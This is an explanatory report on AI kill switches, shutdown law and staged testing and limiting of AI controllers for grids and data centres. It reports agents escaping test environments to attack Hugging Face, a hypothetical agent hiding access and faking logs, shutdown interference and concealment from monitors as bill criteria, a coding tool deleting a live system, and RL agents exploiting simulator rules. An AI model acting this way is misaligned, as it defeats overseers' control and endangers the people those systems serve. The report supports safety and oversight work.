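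### How Montana dropped its shutdown requirement

Montana came close to turning similar advice into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Daniel Zolnikov as Senate Bill 212, was mainly meant to protect the private use of computers from state restrictions. The original bill also had a section on infrastructure controlled by AI, and its official title included "requiring shutdown capabilities". The version the legislature passed replaced those words with "requiring a risk management policy". Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025.

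| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of the deployer | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework |
| Fallback | A fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI | No specific duty |
| Testing and review | Test the policy and review it every year | No specific duty |
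| Timing | Applies when AI controls the facility | After deployment, with no deadline |
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls the facility wholly or in part | Only a "critical" system, one that makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them |

The section as introduced was short, but it covered most of what an engineer would want. It required a way to remove the agent, made the deployer consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and required a tested means of carrying on afterwards. Its weak point was the phrase "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean seconds on a power grid and hours in a warehouse, so a regulator would have had to define it for each sector.

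The section now in force, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), allows an operator to install the agent first and write the policy later. When writing the policy, the operator must consider the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an international standard or another recognised framework. (The statute cites the standard as ISO/IEC 4200, apparently an error for 42001.) A good policy under one of these frameworks may well include a kill switch, but an operator could consider the framework, decide against a switch and still comply if the policy as a whole was reasonable. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the section.

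The narrower definition leaves more operators outside the law. The law exempts AI intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) points out that the law never defines a consequential decision. The owner of a column like the one at Yokkaichi could argue that adjusting two valves is a narrow task. An opponent could reply that a wrong adjustment might shut down the plant.

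Another amendment makes a future kill switch requirement harder to defend in court. The Act lets the state restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed shutting down AI-controlled infrastructure and returning it to human control as one such interest. The enacted law lists only ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown rule, but it would have to establish that the rule serves a compelling interest.

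Neither version gives a reason for the change. Both have the same recitals, which include praise for innovation and American competitiveness, industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing may endanger the public, and a warning against far-reaching restrictions. These recitals justify the Act as a whole and support the stronger and weaker sections equally. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were heading the wrong way on AI out of "fear-mongering" and were making things unfair to business. That remark is consistent with the amendment, but Zolnikov was talking about AI regulation in general, so it doesn't establish why the section was changed.

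### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

Interest in mandatory shutdown returned in the summer of 2026, after several incidents with language-model agents. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The proposals that followed concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

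In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill-switch requirement. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order told two state agencies to convene experts and recommend changes to state law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). One possible change was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. Continual checking is an improvement on only requiring a switch, because a company might otherwise discover in an emergency that its switch had stopped working after a software update. The order itself did not require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

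The recommendations, released on 18 November, include giving state officials the power to order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The legislature would have to pass a law before officials could use this power.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more detailed proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary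 of Homeland Security would give the order through the head of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; the system concealing its capabilities or actions from a monitor; unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage; or a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

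An RL controller in a plant would almost certainly fall outside this bill. An agent that learned to run one distillation column on a simulator needed far less than $100 million of computing, though the Secretary could revise the definitions every year. The bill might still affect utilities that buy services from a frontier developer. When writing the general rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could make switching to a backup system one of the required measures. The emergency power does not explicitly require the Secretary to consider that risk, but it does require the action to be proportionate.

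Supporters of a bill to require kill switches argue that companies currently have no legal duty to be able to stop their own models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but this doesn't show that a switch would work. The argument about legal duty is stronger, because having to build and test a switch burdens a company far less than finding out during an incident that it has none.

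Critics have concentrated on vagueness, feasibility and disruption. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The House bill answers the first question fairly well. Its grounds for action are more open to criticism, because they include pursuing an unintended goal without setting a minimum level of harm. Almost any system trained by reward will sometimes pursue an unintended goal, as the agent in the coin experiment did.

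The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Its sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which a model escaped from a test. The developer could argue that the attack was part of the test, and the government could reply that it happened outside the controlled environment. Clearer wording would settle whether the exclusion covers such an attack.

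Whether a kill switch is feasible depends on what it has to stop. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reports doubts that an emergency shutoff is technically possible, while TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of businesses suddenly losing a model they depend on. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a stop can be as narrow as blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip, or as broad as closing a data centre. Broader measures do more collateral damage. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to end it, and who controls that measure. A criminal using a company's model through an ordinary account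 is much easier to cut off than an agent that has escaped without the company noticing.

The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, published on 14 September. The remark in the headline, that the country would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States, points to the limited reach of a national switch. A British order could bind companies and data centres in Britain, but it would not stop a model running in Virginia. This is a fair objection to a national switch for frontier models, but it does not apply to a rule for AI controllers in British waterworks, where the agent, the pumps and the operator are all within the country.

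### Removing a controller and cutting power to a data centre

People use "kill switch" for two very different operations. In one, an operator removes an agent from a plant. The operator owns the equipment, knows where the agent runs and needs nobody's permission. In the other, a government tries to stop a dangerous model by cutting the electricity to the data centre that runs it. Different companies may own the building, the computers and the model, and any of them may object.

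Cutting the power would often be the wrong way to stop an agent in a plant. Yokogawa's agents can run in the same field controller as the ordinary control loops, so switching off that controller would also shut down the loops the plant falls back on. The plant needs its power and conventional automation to stay on, and a later section explains how engineers build a stop that leaves both running.

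*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published by Brown University on 28 October, concludes that US authorities would have no quick, lawful way to cut power to a data centre running a dangerous model. The paper treats cutting the power as the last of six responses, to use when the others have failed. The developer or user would first try to detect the problem, then disconnect the system from networks and revoke its passwords. Next, the developer would shut down the model, or the data centre's operator would shut down the building. Authorities could then force network companies to cut the data centre's connections and, if that failed, disconnect it from the grid.

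Several obstacles make the last step slow. Investigators first have to find the computers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. Data centres also have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A utility that disconnected the right site might therefore have no effect until the backup ran out. Officials would also be unsure which law lets them give the order. If the companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, with the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

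Colgan and colleagues describe an invented case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates passwords that nobody knows about and sends its owner false logs. The developer cannot stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's version. Colgan and colleagues use the case to show how each earlier response could fail, and they do not estimate how likely such an event is. The evidence about backup power is firmer because it comes from real outages.

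This invented case also exposes a gap in the House bill. The government could order the developer to stop its model, but the developer has no access to the copy causing the damage. The mid-sized firm does have access, but it would probably earn too little from the system to come under the bill. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general on the same grounds, saying they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Even a well-executed power cut would fail if the agent could copy itself to other computers before the order arrived, which they acknowledge as a limit on their analysis.

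Both kinds of stop can affect a utility that relies on a model somebody else runs. Suppose a waterworks uses a frontier developer's model to advise on pumping, and the Secretary orders that model shut down because of an incident at an unrelated company. Under the House bill, the developer would have to notify its users as soon as practicable after the order, and only to the extent practicable. The notice could reach the control room after the model had stopped, so the waterworks would need a fallback that can take over without warning.

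## Testing an agent in a sandbox before it goes live

A fallback limits the harm a faulty agent can do, but it is better to find the fault before the agent controls anything. Engineers can test an agent in five stages, following the official advice to test outside production first. They start with a general simulator, then use a digital twin, which is a simulation of one particular installation, updated with data from it. Next, they test the agent with real control hardware. They then run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its actions are only recorded, and finish with a small live trial. Power grids best illustrate the early stages because researchers have published years of simulator results for them but hardly any field tests.

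### Simulated power grids

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. It advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives the state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the electricity produced and consumed at each substation. The agent then chooses an action, and a power-flow program calculates the new flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects. The run ends in failure if customers lose supply or part of the grid is cut off.

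The agent can switch a line on or off, or split a substation by moving some of its connections to a second busbar, the conductor that joins them. In most rounds since late 2020 it could also pay power stations to change their output. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a substation with seven connections has 55 possible rearrangements, and that a single substation in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000. By default, Grid2Op lets the agent change only one substation and one line per step, and makes it wait before changing the same equipment again.

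In RTE's first Learning to Run a Power Network competition, agents ran a grid of 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that this round simulated only winter conditions, when demand peaks. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harder round in late 2020. In its robustness track, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In its adaptability track, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not trained on.

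Each agent had to run the grid for 24 hidden weeks per track. Completing a week earned 80 points, and cutting operating costs by a further 20% earned the full 100. An agent that did no better than leaving the grid alone scored 0, and an immediate blackout scored −100. A team from Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59 and 51 points. The team narrowed the choice to 1,000 actions, then trained a neural network with an evolutionary method, which tries variations of the network and favours those that keep the grid running longest.

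Marot and colleagues describe some of the winner's moves as seemingly superhuman. But every agent let the grid fail in nine of the 24 weeks that tested robustness, nearly all of them in winter. Every agent also let it fail in seven weeks that tested adaptability, all with high shares of renewable power. No agent earned any of the points for cutting costs.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from learning. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no machine learning and simulated a list of 200 useful actions. The leading RL agents also simulated their best candidates before choosing one. In 2022, as van der Sar and colleagues recount, a learned agent with a search program won, but programs without learning came second and third. Testing an agent that simulates actions before choosing one therefore tests both its policy and the simulator it uses. In live use, the agent would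 need an equally good model of the real grid.

Competition entries were hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and actions and each round used different data. RL2Grid, which researchers built on Grid2Op with help from European grid operators, provides 39 standard tasks. Each run lasts a simulated month instead of the previously usual week. The table gives the average share of the month the grid stayed up. The middle column is for the best RL algorithm alone, and the right-hand column is for the best algorithm with a simple rule based on operators' practice, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity.

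| Simulated grid | RL alone | RL with a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and unexpected outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, outages and batteries | 7% | 28% |

These are standard algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so a specialised agent could do better. Even so, the table shows that success on 14 substations does not reliably predict success on larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues also tested an agent with explicit safety constraints on the 14-substation grid. It kept the grid running for less time and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents.

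Researchers have since come close to solving the smallest grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) combined a neural network with a search through possible sequences of actions, and kept the grid running for 98.43% of the month on average. They conclude that search and rules based on physics may matter more than the learned policy. If the failed months ended halfway through on average, this result would still mean a blackout in about 3% of months, or roughly one every two and a half years. The true blackout rate is probably higher, because the 98.43% figure averages the best result from each of four training runs.

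### How many clean decisions are enough

If an agent makes n decisions, each with the same independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the 95% bound applied earlier to the Yokkaichi trial. If p were higher, n decisions without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

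An agent that decides every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. One failure in ten years is one in 1,051,200 decisions. To show that the true rate is lower, the agent must make about 3 × 1,051,200, or 3.15 million, decisions without a failure, which takes 30 years of operation. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 47 years.

Even 30 years is optimistic, because real decisions are not independent. The 288 decisions an agent makes on one mild day are nearly the same test repeated. Running the agent in fifty data centre halls would produce 30 years of experience in about seven months, but if the halls were all in one city, they would share weather. Engineers also have to start counting again whenever they retrain the policy.

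A simulator that computes a step in a hundredth of a second can run 3.15 million decisions in under nine hours, equal to 30 years of operation at one decision every five minutes. Whether the test is as informative as 30 years of real operation depends on what the simulator represents. The real failure rate is the sum, over every kind of event, of how often the event happens multiplied by the probability that the agent fails when it happens.

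If an agent gets through 300 different simulations of a once-in-ten-years ice storm without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its chance of failing in such a storm below 1%. Collecting the same evidence from real storms would take 3,000 years. But if the simulator omits a line protection fault that occurs once in five years and that the agent always handles badly, the real grid will fail at least once every five years on average, however many million steps the agent has completed in simulation without a failure.

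When a test produces failures, they give a direct estimate of the failure rate. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans trained an agent on a single scenario and found that it could run a 14-substation grid through 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks. This is impressive after so little training, but 35 failures in 1,000 weeks is about one blackout every 29 weeks.

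### Where simulation and reality differ

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, gives two causes. The simulator may have been wrong from the start, or the equipment may have changed since engineers built the simulator. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap into differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. On a grid, for example, a meter might report late, a circuit breaker might open more slowly than expected, demand might respond differently to a change, or an overload might do more damage than the simulated penalty implies. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) gives unknown breaker delays as an example of an error that could lead to a fire or a system-wide shutdown.

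Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that Grid2Op differs from a real grid. Its data are synthetic, and real transmission grids can be many times larger. Real operators must keep the grid secure against the loss of any single component, whereas the simulator disconnects lines at random. Operators also cannot move every connection to every busbar. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), which describes that year's competition winner, adds that operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. The competitions mainly test how well an agent reacts once a line is close to its limit.

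Training favours any behaviour that earns a high reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of a simulator error, so these errors don't average out. For example, if a data centre simulator assumes that chillers start instantly when the real ones take ten minutes, the agent can save energy in simulation by leaving a chiller off until the room is almost at 27 °C. In the real hall, the machines would overheat while the chiller started. If the simulator had made the chillers too slow instead, the agent would only have become more cautious.

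An agent can also exploit the rules of a grid simulator. In RL2Grid, a line can stay overloaded for two steps, or ten minutes, before it disconnects. If the reward counts only survival, an agent loses nothing by overloading a line for that long and then relieving it. Real operators make every effort to prevent overheating. Van der Sar and colleagues tested two versions of an agent, which survived for 8.6% and 8.4% of a simulated run. The version that lasted slightly longer had overloaded lines in 1.29% of steps, against 0.69% for the other. This doesn't prove that it exploited the delay, but a ranking by survival alone would have picked the version that overloaded lines nearly twice as often.

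Developers can check whether an agent relies on a peculiarity of its simulator by running the finished policy in a second simulator that a different team wrote. A sharp drop in performance would suggest that it does. Grid2Op makes this test fairly easy because users can replace its power-flow program with another, including industrial ones. The test won't detect problems caused by something both simulators leave out.

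### Varied simulations and deliberate attacks

The most common remedy for an inaccurate simulator is domain randomisation, which means training the agent in many slightly different simulators. For each run, the training program picks random values for uncertain quantities, such as breaker delays and sensor errors, so the agent has to find a policy that works across the whole range. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two projects in which agents trained this way worked on real accelerators with little or no further training. The method protects only against errors within the chosen ranges, so engineers should base the ranges on measurements.

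Testers can also vary a simulation after training. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Controlon EXL-50U* (2026) describes a controller for the hot gas, or plasma, in a fusion device. In an undisturbed simulation, the controller held the plasma's vertical position to within a millimetre. The team then added typical position errors of two centimetres and a delay of two milliseconds. The plasma oscillated moderately but stayed within safe limits, which the team took as evidence that the controller was ready for hardware.

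In adversarial testing, a second program searches for conditions that make the agent fail. The University of Oldenburg group trains its grid agent against what it calls an "evil twin", which can simulate cyberattacks, extreme weather or a surge in demand. The researchers gave the twin information about a street in Vienna where many residents plug in electric cars at about the same time after work. The twin soon learned to use this pattern to attack the grid, and the grid agent had to learn a defence. The group also converts the agent's policy into a decision tree so that engineers can check which sensor readings lead to which action.

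Results from such methods are mixed. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared how well competition agents prepared the grid for the loss of a line. Agents trained against an opponent did better, and Baidu's winning agent ranked first in almost every scenario. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) disturbed an existing agent on a 14-substation grid and found that in one setting it still survived about 95% as long as usual. But when van der Sar and colleagues had an opponent disconnect lines on a grid of the same size, none of their agents completed a run, even after training against that opponent.

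These results differ partly because the opponents differed. Van der Sar and colleagues note that losing certain lines can make the small grid almost impossible to operate, so no controller could have passed some of the tests. A useful report of an adversarial test therefore has to state what the opponent was allowed to do and whether any known sequence of actions would have saved the grid. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a score of 0% or 95% reflects the controller's ability or the difficulty of the test.

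Failures found in testing can also improve the next version. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, saved the situations in which their agent had acted unsafely and restarted some of its training from them. On a grid of six substations, this produced higher rewards and fewer violations of operating limits than ordinary training. They also warn that tiny changes in the input can make a neural network choose an unsafe action. Programs can prove whether such changes are possible, but they are too slow to run throughout training.

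Before an agent leaves the simulator, it should beat both the existing controller and a simple program that doesn't learn. This is demanding, as van der Sar and colleagues' best agents still fell short of a greedy program, which picks whichever action looks best at that moment. The final test also needs scenarios that nobody used for tuning. In the 2020 competition, one team that had done well in the feedback phase lost ten points when the organisers switched to hidden data. Engineers should also set a separate pass mark for each serious kind of event, such as 300 clean runs through different storms, because an agent can fail in every storm and still have a good average.

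### Digital twins

A policy that works on a standard grid may be wrong for a particular one. Engineers build a digital twin by adjusting a simulator until it reproduces measurements from the actual site. The twin can reveal local problems, such as a line with less spare capacity than its neighbours. Because conditions drift, engineers have to keep repeating the measurements.

*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents in simulation with operating data from the East China Grid. The agents adjusted power stations to stabilise the grid's frequency, and decided within 20 milliseconds. Three of them corrected every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 test cases, which a test measuring only frequency would have missed.

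A twin can forecast ordinary days well without capturing the effects of unfamiliar actions, as happened with the early prediction models in the commercial cooling trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of such forecasts to the energy a data centre saves. Engineers should therefore test whether the twin can predict how the site responded to deliberate changes, using data they held back when they built it. The agent can move to the next stage if it stays within every limit in replays of past disturbances, including when the engineers vary the twin's settings within their margin of error.

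### Tests with real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the physical process is still simulated, but some of the control equipment is real. The agent might send its commands through the same type of controller and network as the plant uses. This can reveal late messages, commands in the wrong units, or a controller that ignores a set-point because another program has locked it. In *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, Ma and Ghamizi (2025) built part of such a system for a small simulated grid. They used industrial monitoring software to send the grid's data in real time to a neural network in the cloud. The neural network only estimated the grid's state, so the experiment tested the data flow, not the effect of any action.

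*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) examines agents that assign industrial jobs using readings that arrive at different times. Such an agent may act on a mixture of old and new readings that doesn't match the state of the plant at any one time. The paper proposes giving the agent a consistent snapshot, cancelling its decision if an important update arrives before the action starts, and recording separately what the agent chose and what the equipment did. Engineers can use these records to tell a bad decision from a good one that the equipment carried out badly.

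Testing with real hardware can show that the agent meets its deadlines and that the connection fails safely, but it does not make the simulated physics any more accurate. Testers should unplug a sensor, delay messages and crash the agent's computer. If the fallback controller takes over every time, the agent is ready to receive live data.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives readings from the working grid while operators or the existing controller run the grid. Engineers can check whether live readings fall outside the range the agent trained on, and how often its proposals differ from the operators' choices. Experienced staff can review the differences. If they examine 300 randomly chosen proposals and find none that would have done harm, they can infer from the 3/n rule that probably fewer than 1% of proposals are harmful. For an agent that makes 288 proposals a day, there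 could still be almost three harmful ones a day, so the review has to be much larger or concentrate on the riskiest actions.

Shadow mode cannot show what the agent's actions would have led to. Suppose the agent would have split a substation at 9:00 but the operator did not. At 9:05 the agent receives readings from a grid where the substation is still whole, so its next choice does not account for the split. Engineers can use the digital twin to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate is only as accurate as the twin.

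Letting operators carry out the suggestions they agree with fills part of this gap, and it is about as far as AI has gone in transmission control rooms. The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses its GridOptions tool to recommend ways to prevent congestion within the next 24 hours, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Its operators make every decision. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%, but that the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for real-time use. A trial of this kind provides no evidence about the suggestions that operators reject.

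An agent should stay in shadow mode long enough to experience each season and a reasonable number of disturbances. It can move beyond shadow mode once reviewers have explained every serious disagreement and the live readings stay within the tested range. If the readings drift outside that range, the agent should go back to the simulator.

### Keeping the test isolated

Until the live trial, the agent should have no way to affect working equipment. The test computers therefore need a separate network and should hold no passwords or keys that work on the live control system. Otherwise, a wrong address in a settings file could send an experimental command to a real chiller. Shadow mode needs live readings, which a one-way link can supply. The link's hardware can carry data out of the plant but cannot carry anything back.

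Language-model agents with command-line access need much stricter isolation than a policy that only outputs valve positions. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the models that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI test.

### A small live trial

Only a live trial shows how the real system responds to the agent. It can reveal wear on equipment, staff working around the agent, and feedback that the twin missed. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* finds that researchers seldom report results from real systems. Exceptions include the 840-hour run at Yokkaichi and the trial by Luo and colleagues in two buildings. A cautious trial on a power grid might cover a few substations at times of low demand, strictly limit the agent, and allow only actions that operators can quickly reverse.

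Ninety days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one a month, and a trial at times of low demand misses the winter peaks that caused so many failures in the competitions. The trial is more useful as a check on the simulations. Before it starts, engineers can write down what the twin predicts for each type of action, including the flow on every nearby line and a margin of error. Within a few weeks, they can compare these predictions with hundreds of measured responses.

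If the measurements match and the agent breaks no limits, the operator has grounds to extend the trial gradually to more substations and busier hours. If they don't match, the agent should return to shadow mode even if nothing went wrong. The engineers would have to correct the twin and run the simulated storms again, because the earlier clean runs came from a model they now know is inaccurate.

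## Limiting what a live agent can do

An agent that passes its live trial has experienced only a few weeks or months of weather and faults, so engineers should keep some of the sandbox's restrictions in place permanently. They can limit the agent to a short list of permitted actions, restrict how far and how fast it changes each setting, and give it login credentials that work only for those actions. They can also add a shield, a separate program that checks each action before it reaches the equipment.

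### Permitted actions, rates and credentials

A good list of permitted actions prevents some accidents before any checking begins. In their trial on commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues let the agent run one to three cooling towers and one to three of each kind of water pump. The agent could not choose zero, so no error in the learned policy could switch off every pump. It could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C).

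Limits on the rate of change give people time to react. Suppose the data centre's controller accepts set-points from 18 to 24 °C and lets the agent change the set-point by at most 0.5 °C every five minutes. A faulty agent would need an hour to go from the coldest setting to the warmest. But if a chiller failed, an hour would be too slow a return to 18 °C. Engineers can solve this by allowing large steps towards the cold end and only small ones towards the warm end. Switching power lines has no comparable safe direction, because opening or closing one line can overload another.

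The limits should be in a local controller that the agent cannot reprogram. If they are part of the agent's software, a single bug can disable both the agent's judgement and its limits.

An agent's credentials should be limited for the same reason. The cooling agent's account should be able only to read the sensors and write one set-point, so that an intruder who steals the password can change only that set-point. An interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 shows the risk of broader access. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. The tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*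 adds that such tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes.

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards denies AI agent caused outage* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. It also quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

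The two sides disagree about blame and the number of outages, and Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. Even on Amazon's account, narrower permissions would have limited the damage, whether a person or a program gave the command. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (December 2026) reported that AWS had previewed separate identities and rule checks for agents. With its own identity, an agent can have fewer rights than the engineer who starts it. Kiro is a coding tool, but the same precaution applies equally to plant controllers.

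### How a shield checks an action

Fixed limits stay the same when conditions change, but a set-point of 24 °C may be harmless on a cool night and dangerous when one chiller is out of service. A shield instead checks each proposed action against the current state of the equipment.

In the data centre, the agent might propose 24 °C. The shield gives this number and the latest sensor readings to a model of the hall, which predicts temperatures over the next 15 minutes. A program compares the predictions with a list of constraints, such as a maximum of 26 °C at every thermometer. If the predictions satisfy them all, the shield sends the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise the shield can try 23.5 °C, then 23 °C, and send the first value that passes. If no value passes, the shield replaces the proposal with an action that engineers prepared in advance, such as full cooling, or hands control to the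 fallback controller.

The model's predictions may be wrong, so a careful shield leaves a margin. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks on the same data with different random starting values, and accepted an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ), u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. The team used α = 1. With a limit of 26 °C, a setting with an average prediction of 25.4 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C passes, because μ + ασ is 25.7 °C. A setting with a cooler average of 25.2 °C but a standard deviation of 1.1 °C fails, because the total is 26.3 °C.

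The networks usually disagree most about actions that were rare in their training data, so the test tends to reject unfamiliar actions. However, σ measures disagreement, not error. If all ten networks learned from the same faulty thermometer, they could agree closely on the wrong temperature.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

The AI that manages cooling in Google's data centres is the best-known example of a system that went from giving advice to running equipment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version. The team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended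 settings would stay within operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

The 40% cut in cooling energy amounted to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy a building uses beyond what its computers need, but a much smaller cut in total electricity use. If the PUE is 1.12, the overhead is 12 units for every 100 the computers use, so cutting it by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6%. The supporting data Evans and Gao published consisted of a graph of one "typical day" of testing.

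The operators learned from the recommendations, for instance that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system was now controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

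Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects the sensor readings, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The program eliminates actions it has low confidence in and checks its choice against safety constraints that the operators defined. It then sends the instruction to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints. This second check can stop a bad instruction even if the cloud program has a bug or an intruder has altered it.

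Google listed eight safety mechanisms. Besides the confidence filter and the two-layer check, the system keeps the cloud and the site in constant communication and monitors continuously for broken constraints. If the AI breaks one, the system automatically moves to a neutral state without sudden changes. The site's ordinary rules remain available as a backup. Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

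The improvement in energy used per unit of cooling was 12% when direct control began and rose to about 30% over nine months. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the checks rejected an action or operators switched the AI off, which would be much better evidence about the safeguards than the savings are.

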